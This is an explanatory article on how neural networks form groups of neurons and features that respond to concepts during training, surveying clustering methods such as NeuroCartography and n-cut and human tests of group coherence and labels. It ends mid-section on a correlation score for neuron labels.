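# Human Checking of How a Neural Network Groups Its Concepts During Training

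## Concept groups inside a network and the idea of checking them early

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection (its weight) until the outputs come close to the right answers. During training, units inside the network begin to respond to recognisable things, such as dog faces, wheels or the past tense. Nobody programs these responses, and they change as training continues. Under several proposals, people would inspect these responses during training, preferably early, and correct the ones they object to. Whether this is workable depends on how the responses arise and how much a person learns by looking at them.

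### Neurons, features and groups

Each unit is a neuron. For every input, it produces a number called its activation, and a high activation means a strong response. Suppose one layer of an image network has three neurons. The first responds to dog faces, the second to wheels, and the third to both. A photograph of a dog produces the activations 4, 0 and 3, and a photograph of a car produces 0, 4 and 3. This list of numbers is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Real layers have many more neurons. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, an image classifier with 512 neurons in a single late layer.

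The third neuron in the example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so we can't tell from its activation of 3 whether the photograph shows a dog or a car. Real networks contain many such neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate this neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share.

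Because single neurons can be ambiguous, researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing. In the example, "dog" could be the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "wheel" the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6). A photograph of a dog beside a car then produces 4, 4 and 6, which is five times the "dog" direction plus five times the "wheel" direction. The pattern across all three neurons is clearer, even though the third neuron is still ambiguous by itself. The two directions overlap, which causes some interference. Along the "dog" direction, the dog photograph measures 5, and the car photograph measures 1.8 instead of the ideal zero.

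Researchers have not settled why networks mix features in this way. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Under this hypothesis, the overlap causes little interference as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found a case consistent with superposition, in which one layer of their image classifier has a fairly clean car neuron and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two alternative explanations. The features may simply lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons, or random noise during training may favour spreading each feature over several neurons as a kind of backup.

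To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A successful autoencoder would turn 4, 4, 6 into "five of this, five of that", having learned both directions from many photographs without being given the words "dog" and "wheel". In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activations, and let only 32 be active at once.

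A group is a set of neurons or features that someone judges to respond to the same concept, and a grouping is the full set of groups. Groups with several members are common. Bau and colleagues found more than one airplane neuron in VGG-16, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes several floppy-ear neurons in a single network, which respond to ears of different droopiness, length and surroundings. The polysemantic neuron in the example fits badly into any grouping of neurons because it belongs with both the dog neurons and the wheel neurons. Grouping features instead avoids this problem if the autoencoder has found the right features.

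### Why groups form, and why they come without names

Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels named scenes, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not objects, yet one neuron became an airplane detector. On a different collection of photographs, a threshold on this neuron's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Neurons in the same layer matched 51 object classes, as well as various parts, materials and colours. Object detectors plausibly form because one detector can help the network recognise several scenes, as an airplane detector does for aviation scenes. Consistent with this, the neurons that best matched human concepts were the ones that mattered to many scene classes. Object detectors can also form without scene labels, since networks trained on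 unlabelled photographs only to generate realistic pictures developed neurons for trees and doors.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how such structure arises. It studies a network with one hidden layer that receives an item, such as a canary, and must output its properties, such as being able to move and fly. The correlations between items and properties in the training data break down into separate distinctions, each with a strength *s*. One distinction divides animals from plants, a weaker one divides birds from fish, and another divides flowers from trees. If the network starts with almost no knowledge, at a small initial strength ε, it needs a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε) to learn a distinction, where τ depends on the learning rate. A distinction twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long.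 The network separates animals from plants first and then learns the finer distinctions, each fairly suddenly after a long period of little change. The derivation holds for a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add, but a simulation of an ordinary network shows the same order.

The same mathematics shows why the groups have no names. In the solution, the weights into the hidden layer contain an arbitrary matrix Q, and the weights out of it contain the inverse of Q. The two cancel, so the network gives the same answers whatever Q is. But each choice of Q spreads "animal" over the hidden neurons differently, so the task does not determine which neuron carries which distinction. Ordinary networks are less arbitrary because they pass each neuron's output separately through a nonlinear function, which gives individual neurons a special standing, as Bereska and Gavves explain. Even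 so, training produces only "neuron 150", and the label "airplane" has to come from a person or from a program that a person has equipped with words.

The name a person gives a concept can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, notes that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane, and the same photographs fit both descriptions. Automatic naming can also mislead. Bau and colleagues scored every neuron against 1,825 concepts and labeled it with the best match, but the right concept may be missing from the list. Some things also have no convenient word, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, an example from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

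### Optional supervision

Under optional supervision, training runs without human input, but people may inspect or correct groups when they choose. Developers would save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and a program would divide its neurons or features into groups. For each group, the program would collect the top-activating examples, which are the inputs on which the group's members are most active. A human rater would look through as many groups as time allows and could give a group a label (a short description, such as "dog faces"), leave it alone, or mark it as a mistake, for instance because it combines dog faces with wheels. Training would then continue with any corrections, or unchanged if no one had reviewed the groups. For the correcting step, *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* suggests training neurons to match their labels and then freezing them, while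 *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* would pin a labelled concept to a chosen place in the representation.

One reason to check early is that there may be less to inspect. If a network has so far only separated animals from plants, a rater has only that distinction to judge. Early groups may also already make sense to people. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025) found that, early in training, the overlap between the neurons a language model uses for different concepts comes to agree with people's judgements of how similar those concepts are.

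Checking early might also let people correct a bad grouping before later learning builds on it. According to research on critical learning periods cited in *Selective regularization*, networks lose flexibility early in training, and their patterns of connection become steadily harder to reshape. Measurements of a small language model by Stecher and colleagues are consistent with this. Of the features active at the end of training, 64% were linked, through nested patterns of response, to a core of about 50 long-lived features. Most of these core features were present after the first 1% of training. This nesting is a correlation, so it does not prove that changing the core would have changed the features linked to it.

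Coarse early groups also have a drawback. A rater who approves "animals" has not approved how the network will later tell dogs from wolves, and cannot catch a mistake in that distinction until the network starts to make it.

There are two reasons to doubt the value of checking concept groups early. The groups may not last, since Stecher and colleagues found that features appeared and vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Working with features may also be more useful later. Goodfire, a company that develops ways to steer training using features, expects in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that most of the initial benefit will come after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. By then, most of the internal structure has formed and there is more to work with.

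The other doubt is that people may not have time to check enough groups. GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by present standards, has about 307,000 neurons. At one minute per neuron, checking a single checkpoint once would take about 5,100 hours, well over two years of full-time work. Many neurons would also be hard to explain. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote short explanations for all of them, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Sorting neurons into groups shortens the list, but according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, any grouping that makes the list manageable for people also loses information.

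The doubts pull in opposite directions. Waiting gives the groups time to settle, and it also gives them time to multiply.

### Four claims about one group

Suppose a rater looks at the top-activating examples of a group, sees dog after dog, and writes "this group is the concept *dog face*". That sentence can make four different claims:

1. The members of the group belong together.
2. The label fits both when the group is active and when it is not.
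3. The network uses the group in the way the label suggests.
4. The group remains the same later in training.

A group can satisfy one of these and fail another, so each needs its own test.

To check whether the members of a group belong together, people can compare them with one another and with neurons outside the group. Olah and colleagues did this for a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They took images that activated one neuron and rotated them. That neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle became active, and together the family covered the full circle. This is much better evidence than finding that two neurons tend to be active on the same images. Olah and colleagues note that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would also be active together, even though they detect different things.

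A rater has to look beyond the top-activating examples to find out whether a label fits. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier AlexNet that looks like a detector for monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show one. But the other 1,182 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the test images fell below that level of activation, and 72 of them did not activate the neuron at all. When the threshold was lowered to the point that best separates butterflies from everything else, butterflies made up less than 1% of the images above it. This is partly because fewer than two in every thousand test images showed a monarch butterfly, but that rarity does not explain why the neuron missed some butterflies. A rater who saw only the top 60 images would have confidently approved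 a label that describes only the neuron's strongest activations.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention, which means switching off, amplifying or replacing part of the network's activity to see what changes. Bau and colleagues switched off the four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network even filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Such a specific effect supports both the neurons' label and the claim that the network uses them.

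A feature with a convincing label may have little effect on a model's predictions. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 long-lived features of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Switching off all 32 features with reasonably confident labels at once raised the model's prediction error by 0.001 nats (the unit of error), which is indistinguishable from zero. Switching off the other 19, largely broken characters and separators that are hard to describe, raised it by 0.91 nats. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.06 to 2.55, and the test covered only this one small model. Still, a rater who checked only the readable features would have been examining the group that, in this test, hardly affected the model's predictions.

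Testing whether a group stays the same requires at least two checkpoints and a definition of "the same". A group might keep responding to dog faces while the neurons that carry it change, or the same neurons might remain while their response gradually changes. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the match between linguistic categories and the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words peaked about 15% of the way through training, but the numbers kept changing substantially long after that. A rater who cares about what a group responds to could call it stable despite such changes, but a rater who wants to correct the group by changing particular weights would have to find it again at every checkpoint.

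## Obtaining a grouping that people can inspect

A program has to form the groups before people can judge them. It needs a measure of how alike two neurons are and a rule for how alike they must be to share a group. Researchers have measured likeness by the inputs that neurons respond to, the connections between neurons, and the effects neurons have on the rest of the network. These measures can give different results for the same two neurons, so the choice of measure affects which groups raters see.

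### Neurons that respond to the same images

The most direct approach is to group neurons that share top-activating examples. This suits human inspection because raters would look at the same images that were used to form the groups. NeuroCartography, a 2021 system for exploring image classifiers, starts this way. Its developers used it to group neurons within each layer of InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

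For each neuron, the program collects the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate it most. It then compares neurons by the Jaccard similarity of their image sets A and B, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either:

*s* = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two neurons that share 36 of their top images have 364 different images between them, so *s* is 36/364, or about 0.10.

Comparing every pair directly would be slow, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. NeuroCartography estimates the similarities instead:

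1. Min-hashing replaces each image set with a short code. The program puts all the images in a random order and records which of a neuron's top images comes first. Two neurons get the same record with probability *s*. This is because any image in the combined set is equally likely to come first, and the records match only if that image belongs to both sets.
2. The program repeats this with 6,000 random orders and divides each neuron's 6,000 records into *b* = 2,000 bands of *r* = 3 records.
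3. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts the neurons into buckets, band by band. Neurons with the same three records in a band share a bucket, and two neurons go into the same group if they share a bucket in at least one band.

All three records in a band match with probability *s*³. The chance that two neurons land together at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

Cars and roads often appear in the same photographs, so this first stage may put car neurons and road neurons together. The second stage separates them by where in the image they respond. In this kind of network, a neuron applies one detector across the whole image and produces an activation map, a grid showing where it responded. For each group from the first stage, the program samples up to 100 of the members' top images and compares the areas where the neurons are active, again using Jaccard similarity and hashing.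 Car neurons and road neurons usually end up in different groups because they respond to different areas, while two neurons that respond to a dog's nose stay together.

One of the resulting groups contains neurons that respond to watermarks. A person might want to correct such a group, since a watermark has nothing to do with the object in the photograph. In a large human evaluation, the developers found that people could recognise coherent concepts in the groups.

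### How settings change the groups

With NeuroCartography's settings, two neurons with a similarity of 0.05 land together in the first stage about 22% of the time. At a similarity of 0.10, they do so about 86% of the time. The developers tried values of *r* from 2 to 5, and the formula shows how much depends on that choice when *b* stays at 2,000:

| Shared top images (of 200) | Similarity *s* | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 5 |
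|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 99% | 22% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 36 | 0.10 | 100% | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 67 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 47% |

Two neurons that share 19 top images are almost certainly grouped together at *r* = 2 and almost never at *r* = 5. Neither result is plainly wrong. Nineteen images is less than a tenth of each neuron's set of 200, but two sets of that size drawn at random from 1.2 million images would share only about 0.03 on average. The neurons clearly have something in common, and a person has to decide whether it is enough to group them.

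The developers chose *r* = 3 because middle values gave groups whose example images looked coherent, so human judgement shaped the groups before any rater saw them. Other settings mattered less, as the groups changed little when the number of sampled images varied between 50 and 200 and stabilised once *b* reached 1,500.

The second stage has a less visible setting, the number of images on which two neurons must match. NeuroCartography requires only one. With its 20 bands of 15 records, two neurons whose active areas overlap by 0.6 match on a given image about 1% of the time. If they overlap that much on all 100 images, the chance of at least one match rises to about 61%. A rule that required matches on most of the images would almost always separate them.

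### Neurons with strong connections

Shared images show what neurons respond to, but they do not show whether the network treats those neurons as a unit. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for units in the network's weights. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection has a strength equal to the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. A good division has strong connections inside the groups and weak ones between them. Their measure of this is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

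n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the group's members, of the strengths of each member's connections. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that finds an approximate answer. They set the number of groups to 12.

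If we pick one of the 12 groups at random, and then one of its connections with probability proportional to its strength, the chance that the connection leaves the group is the n-cut divided by 12. The average n-cut was 8.35 for small networks trained with dropout and pruning, two common techniques, to recognise handwritten digits. On average, about 70% of a group's connection strength therefore left the group.

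That number needs a comparison, because any network with uneven weights can be divided in some way that looks fairly good. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the weights but destroys their arrangement, and clustered the result. They repeated this 50 times for each network. In the shuffled versions, about 77% of the connection strength left the groups, and each of the five trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles.

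Comparison with shuffled networks can also reverse a conclusion. On the digits task, networks trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, were less clustered than random arrangements of the same weights. Their n-cut averaged 9.06, while shuffled versions averaged 6.50. L1 regularisation had lowered the average from 10.02, which looks like better grouping, but the low n-cut came from the mix of large and tiny weights.

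Results for larger networks were mixed. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but the margins were small. In VGG-16, 65% of connection strength ran between groups, compared with 68% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, reports that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions. It describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

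This method forms groups without using images, so the choice of test data doesn't affect them. But a human checker then has nothing to look at until someone collects each group's top-activating examples, and those may not share a theme.

### Neurons with a shared function

Other methods use a neuron's effects to decide which neurons to study or how to group them. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) began with the output for one class, such as "bee", and worked backwards through an image classifier. For a given neuron, they looked for "core concept neurons", the neurons in the previous layer whose removal would most change the given neuron's top 50 image patches. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's contribution from the network's gradients and kept the top 16.

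Cao and colleagues then sorted each core neuron's top patches into clusters of similar patches, which they called semantic groups. A neuron that responds to both petals and wheels would have a semantic group for each. Next, they merged similar semantic groups from different neurons, and neurons with a semantic group in the same merged set formed a neuron group. The method therefore uses function mainly to choose the neurons, and then groups them by what they respond to.

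Considering only influential neurons makes the list much shorter and the findings more useful. In the classifier ResNet50, the groups for "bee" included one for pink petals and one for green backgrounds. Both were highly active on many photographs that the network had misclassified as bees. When Cao and colleagues switched off these groups, the network stopped predicting "bee" for those photographs, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Each set of groups covers only one class, though, so inspecting the whole network would mean repeating the process for every class.

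In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped a language model's neurons by their effects as well as their inputs. For each neuron, they estimated how much each word of a prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next word. Two neurons counted as similar only if they matched on both. Neurons that respond to the same words often push the answer in opposite directions. A method that looks only at top-activating examples would tend to put such neurons together, and switching off the group would then change the answer little because the effects would partly cancel. With 16 groups, ordinary clustering of the combined measurements produced groups in which 14.4% of the pairs had entirely opposite effects. Requiring a match on both measurements reduced this to 0.1%.

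On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found a group that the program labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off reduced the probability of the answer "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. As with NeurFlow, such groups are specific to a task, so two neurons that play the same role in questions about capitals may play different roles elsewhere.

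### Neurons that belong in several groups

A hard division puts every neuron in exactly one group, which works poorly for polysemantic neurons. The NeuroCartography paper acknowledges that its system cannot split a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Suppose that half of a neuron's 200 top images show cats and half show cars, and that it shares the cat images with a pure cat neuron and the car images with a pure car neuron. Its similarity to each is 100/300, or 0.33, which is high enough for NeuroCartography's first stage to match it with both almost every time. If groups cannot overlap, all three neurons end up in one group, even though the cat neuron and the car neuron share no images. Comparing activation maps does not help, because the mixed neuron responds to the same parts of the cats as the cat neuron does. A rater would see cats and cars together and might mark the group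 as a mistake in the network, when the network has a good neuron for each and the mistake is in how the neurons were grouped.

One remedy is to let groups overlap. In NeurFlow, a neuron with two semantic groups can belong to two neuron groups. In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) started from a single image instead. They found the images that switch nearly the same neurons on and off, then selected the neurons whose on-or-off states best distinguish those images from the rest. Each starting image gets its own selection, so a neuron can appear in many selections. The number of neurons selected is again a setting, and Chang and colleagues note that larger selections capture more specific concepts.

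Letting groups share neurons makes them easier to read but harder to correct. If a neuron belongs to both a cat group and a car group, changing its weights to fix the cat group will probably affect the car group too.

The other remedy is to group something other than neurons. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) split a neuron that responds to both apples and sports. They clustered its top 100 images by the activations of the whole layer and averaged each cluster to get a direction, one for apples and one for sports. A distance threshold controls how finely the method divides the images. For another neuron, a low threshold gave separate directions for underwater scenes and scuba divers, and a higher one merged them. The method also discards clusters with fewer than five images, so it dropped three of the apple-and-sports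 neuron's top images, which showed net-like patterns, before anyone could inspect them.

Sparse autoencoders find such directions for a whole layer at once, but only if the training examples are varied enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if a network has only seen cats on sofas, the autoencoder might find a single "cat on sofa" feature, even if the network computes "cat" and "sofa" separately.

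### Grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder may produce tens of thousands of features, so people also need them grouped. The obvious way is to group features that point in similar directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) connects two features of the language model Mistral-7B if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.5, and treats each connected set as a cluster. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead looks for features whose directions lie in the same low-dimensional space.

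The directions of features can be a poor guide to which ones belong together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined concepts with a range of values, such as days of the week, colours and temperatures. Autoencoders often divide such a concept among features that each cover part of the range. Features for Wednesday and Thursday belong together, but they need not point in similar directions and are seldom active at the same time. Their relationship might be easier to recognise from how consistently one is off when the other is on.

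To detect both kinds of relationship, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each feature a value *s*ᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and models the probability of a whole pattern as

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active in general. *J*ᵢⱼ captures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if each tends to exclude the other. Strong links of either sign can put features in the same group.

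Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions did not recover them. The test was small. The researchers also call grouping features after training a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the links less clear.

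Features' directions do carry information at a coarser scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 features of the language model Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than in randomised comparisons. Dividing the features into two groups gave one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three groups, the English group split into dialogue and short messages, and scientific papers. Both divisions make sense to a reader, and nothing in the data determines which one a rater should receive.

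Researchers can also group features by their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that sorting the features involved in a single model answer by hand can take one to two hours. They had a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions, which cost about 60 cents for 585 features. Their instructions allowed the model to leave features ungrouped, and on 15 test prompts it placed an average of about 208 features in groups. By contrast, the instructions in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) require the model to assign every feature to exactly one of a fixed number of clusters. A rater may then find features that fit no cluster in a group that would otherwise look clean. Leaving these features out gives tidier groups, but people who want to know what the network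 has learned also need to look at them.

### Groups in the network and groups in the analysis

A clustering program returns groups whether or not the network has any, so its output is no evidence that the network computes with those groups. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026), for example, uses k-means to sort neurons from several layers of an audio generator into six clusters. K-means divides items into however many clusters the user requests, so it would also return six clusters for random numbers.

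Better evidence comes from changing the network's task and checking whether the groups change accordingly. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, both digits were the same, and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately. As expected, the networks that added digits were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than the networks that named them. The result suggests that connection groups can reflect separate computations, although it does not show that each group handled one digit.

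A group produced by training may still have no meaning for people. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. But when the task was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. The noise contained no concepts, so any concept a rater named for those groups would have been invented.

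The number of groups also matters. Filan and colleagues got much the same results with 4, 7 or 10 groups as with 12. But with two groups, none of the 40 networks they tested was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. An analyst who had tried only two groups would have concluded that these networks had no groups.

People can also build groups into the network before training. Filan and colleagues gave each neuron one of ten random tags, then strengthened the initial connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training on digits and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions, and accuracy did not fall. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. Where it works, the groups are in the weights, but because the tags were random, someone still has to find out what each group does.

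Researchers have no agreed method to compare a new grouping with, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its groups only with random ones. It also acknowledges that its developers adjusted the thresholds on trial cases without measuring how much the results depend on them. Varying the thresholds is an easy precaution. If a group such as "dog faces" appears across a range of thresholds, a rater can judge it with more confidence than a group that appears at only one.

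Anyone comparing checkpoints should also keep the settings fixed, or a change in the program could look like a change in the network. Even with fixed settings, a pair of neurons near a threshold can change groups after a tiny change in similarity. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also change its features. Crosscoders partly avoid this by using one list of features for several checkpoints.

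## Asking people whether a group represents one concept

It is safer to give raters a task with a right answer than to show them a group's top-activating examples and ask whether the examples belong together. People can find a common theme in almost any collection. A rater who wants to be helpful may say that a dog, a sofa and a lamp belong together because all three are found in a home.

### The intruder test

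In an intruder test, raters see several members of a group mixed with an outsider and have to tell which ones belong. The outsider is easy to spot if the members share an obvious concept, but raters can only guess if the members have nothing in common.

The test comes from research on topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of many documents into lists of words that tend to occur together, called topics. Like the groups in a neural network, these lists come without names. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed people six words, five of them among the most probable in one topic, and asked which word did not belong. Nearly everyone would pick out "gravel" from "violin, cello, gravel, flute, oboe, harp". The sixth word was always improbable in that topic but probable in another, so it would not stand out just because it was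 rare. The topic models that best predicted unseen documents sometimes had topics that made less sense to people, so a model's accuracy did not show whether people would understand its groups.

With six items, a rater who guesses finds the outsider one time in six. If five raters all guess, the chance that at least three of them find it is about 3.5%. So when at least three of five raters find the outsider, that is fairly good evidence that a particular group is coherent. But if a network had 1,000 incoherent groups, about 35 would pass by luck.

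The difficulty of the test depends on how closely the outsider resembles the group's members. If a group mixes dogs, wolves and foxes, raters will still easily reject a neuron that responds to wheels, so a similar outsider would reveal more about the group. O'Mahony and colleagues, who split polysemantic neurons into separate directions, used similar outsiders. Their raters had to tell apart images from two directions that came from the same neuron, which tests whether the split was justified. To avoid choosing flattering cases, the researchers used the first eight neurons and selected images at random from those that best matched each direction.

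### How coherent the groups look

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests ConceptEvo, a system that places neurons from different networks and training stages on a shared map and groups those that lie close together. The test follows the method of the human evaluation in *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021).

They recruited 260 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each rater nine tasks. Each task showed six neurons in random order, with nine patches per neuron from the images that activated it most. Five of the neurons came from one group, and the sixth was a random outsider. The instructions did not mention that there might be an outsider. Raters selected all the neurons they thought had a similar meaning, then wrote a short description of the concept.

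Park and colleagues reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that the raters' choices rank a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen outsider. A value of 0.5 means that raters cannot tell members from outsiders, and 1 means that they always can. Simple accuracy would be a poor way to score this task because a rater who selected all six neurons without looking would be right about five of them, or 83%.

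The area under the curve was 0.90 for groups within a single well-trained network and 0.86 for groups that combined neurons from different networks and stages of training. Raters could therefore usually see what the members had in common, even when the neurons came from separately trained networks.

These are averages over many groups, so they don't identify which groups failed, and a person who wants to correct a network needs to know that. They also combine different stages of training, so groups from the first few rounds may have looked less coherent than the rest. Because the outsiders were random, the result shows only that members resembled one another more than they resembled an arbitrary neuron, and a group that mixed dogs with wolves could easily have passed.

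### Whether raters see the same concept

Raters who agree on which neurons belong together can still disagree about why. Park and colleagues therefore compared the descriptions that different raters wrote for the same group. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that converts phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

| Descriptions compared | Average similarity |
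|---|---|
| All descriptions, regardless of group | 0.28 |
| Same group, different networks and training stages | 0.38 |
| Same group, one network at different training stages | 0.40 |
| Same group, one well-trained network | 0.40 |
| Same group, picked by hand | 0.455 |

People use different words even for things that plainly belong together, so the hand-picked groups give an idea of how similar descriptions can be. Raters' descriptions of ConceptEvo's groups were between 57% and 69% of the way from unrelated descriptions to this benchmark, so they clearly had something in common.

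It is harder to tell whether the raters had the same concept in mind. Park and colleagues wanted their measure to treat "vehicle wheels", "cars" and "trucks" as similar, which is reasonable when allowing for differences in wording. But a group that responds to wheels, unlike one that responds to cars, should also respond to a bicycle. Someone deciding whether to correct the group needs to know which concept it responds to.

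Raters could all agree on a wrong label, such as "plane" for Räz's shiny tubes.

Agreement also looks much higher when raters only have to approve a label. O'Mahony and colleagues showed people four sets of images, each with a proposed label, and participants agreed with the labels 97% of the time. A person who sees the word "dog" beside pictures of dogs' noses has little reason to object, but might have written "nose" if asked to name the concept. Under optional supervision, it would be better to collect a few labels from raters before showing them the program's suggestion.

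### What top-activating examples leave out

Many studies test a neuron's label by asking raters whether it fits the examples that activate the neuron most. A typical example is *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a program that describes neurons automatically. It tested 200 random neurons per layer, or all neurons in smaller layers. For each neuron, three raters looked at the 10 images that activated it most and rated the description on a five-point scale. On average they agreed with the descriptions, most of all for neurons in very early and very late layers.

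To see what such a test leaves out, think of a label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. There are two ways to measure how good the prediction is:

- Recall is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that the label covers.
- Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label that activate the neuron.

Raters who see only top-activating examples can measure recall, since every image they see activates the neuron, but only for the strongest activations. They cannot measure precision, because they never see images that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive. (Anyone who thinks of the neuron as predicting the concept would swap the terms "recall" and "precision".)

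The supposed butterfly detector in AlexNet shows how large the difference can be. At the activation level its top 60 images reach, the label has 98% recall but less than 5% precision, because most images of monarch butterflies activate the neuron less strongly.

Tests based on recall favour labels that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs, all of its top images also fit the label "animal", and even "photograph". Raters might complain that such labels are vague, but they couldn't tell from the images that the labels are wrong.

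### Scoring a label on the whole dataset

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, score a label by how well it predicts a neuron's activation across a whole dataset. For each input *i*, *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is the correlation between the two over all *N* inputs:

ρ = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*)(*c*ᵢ − mean of *c*) / (SD of *a* × SD of *c*)

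where SD is the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the concept predicts the activation perfectly and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

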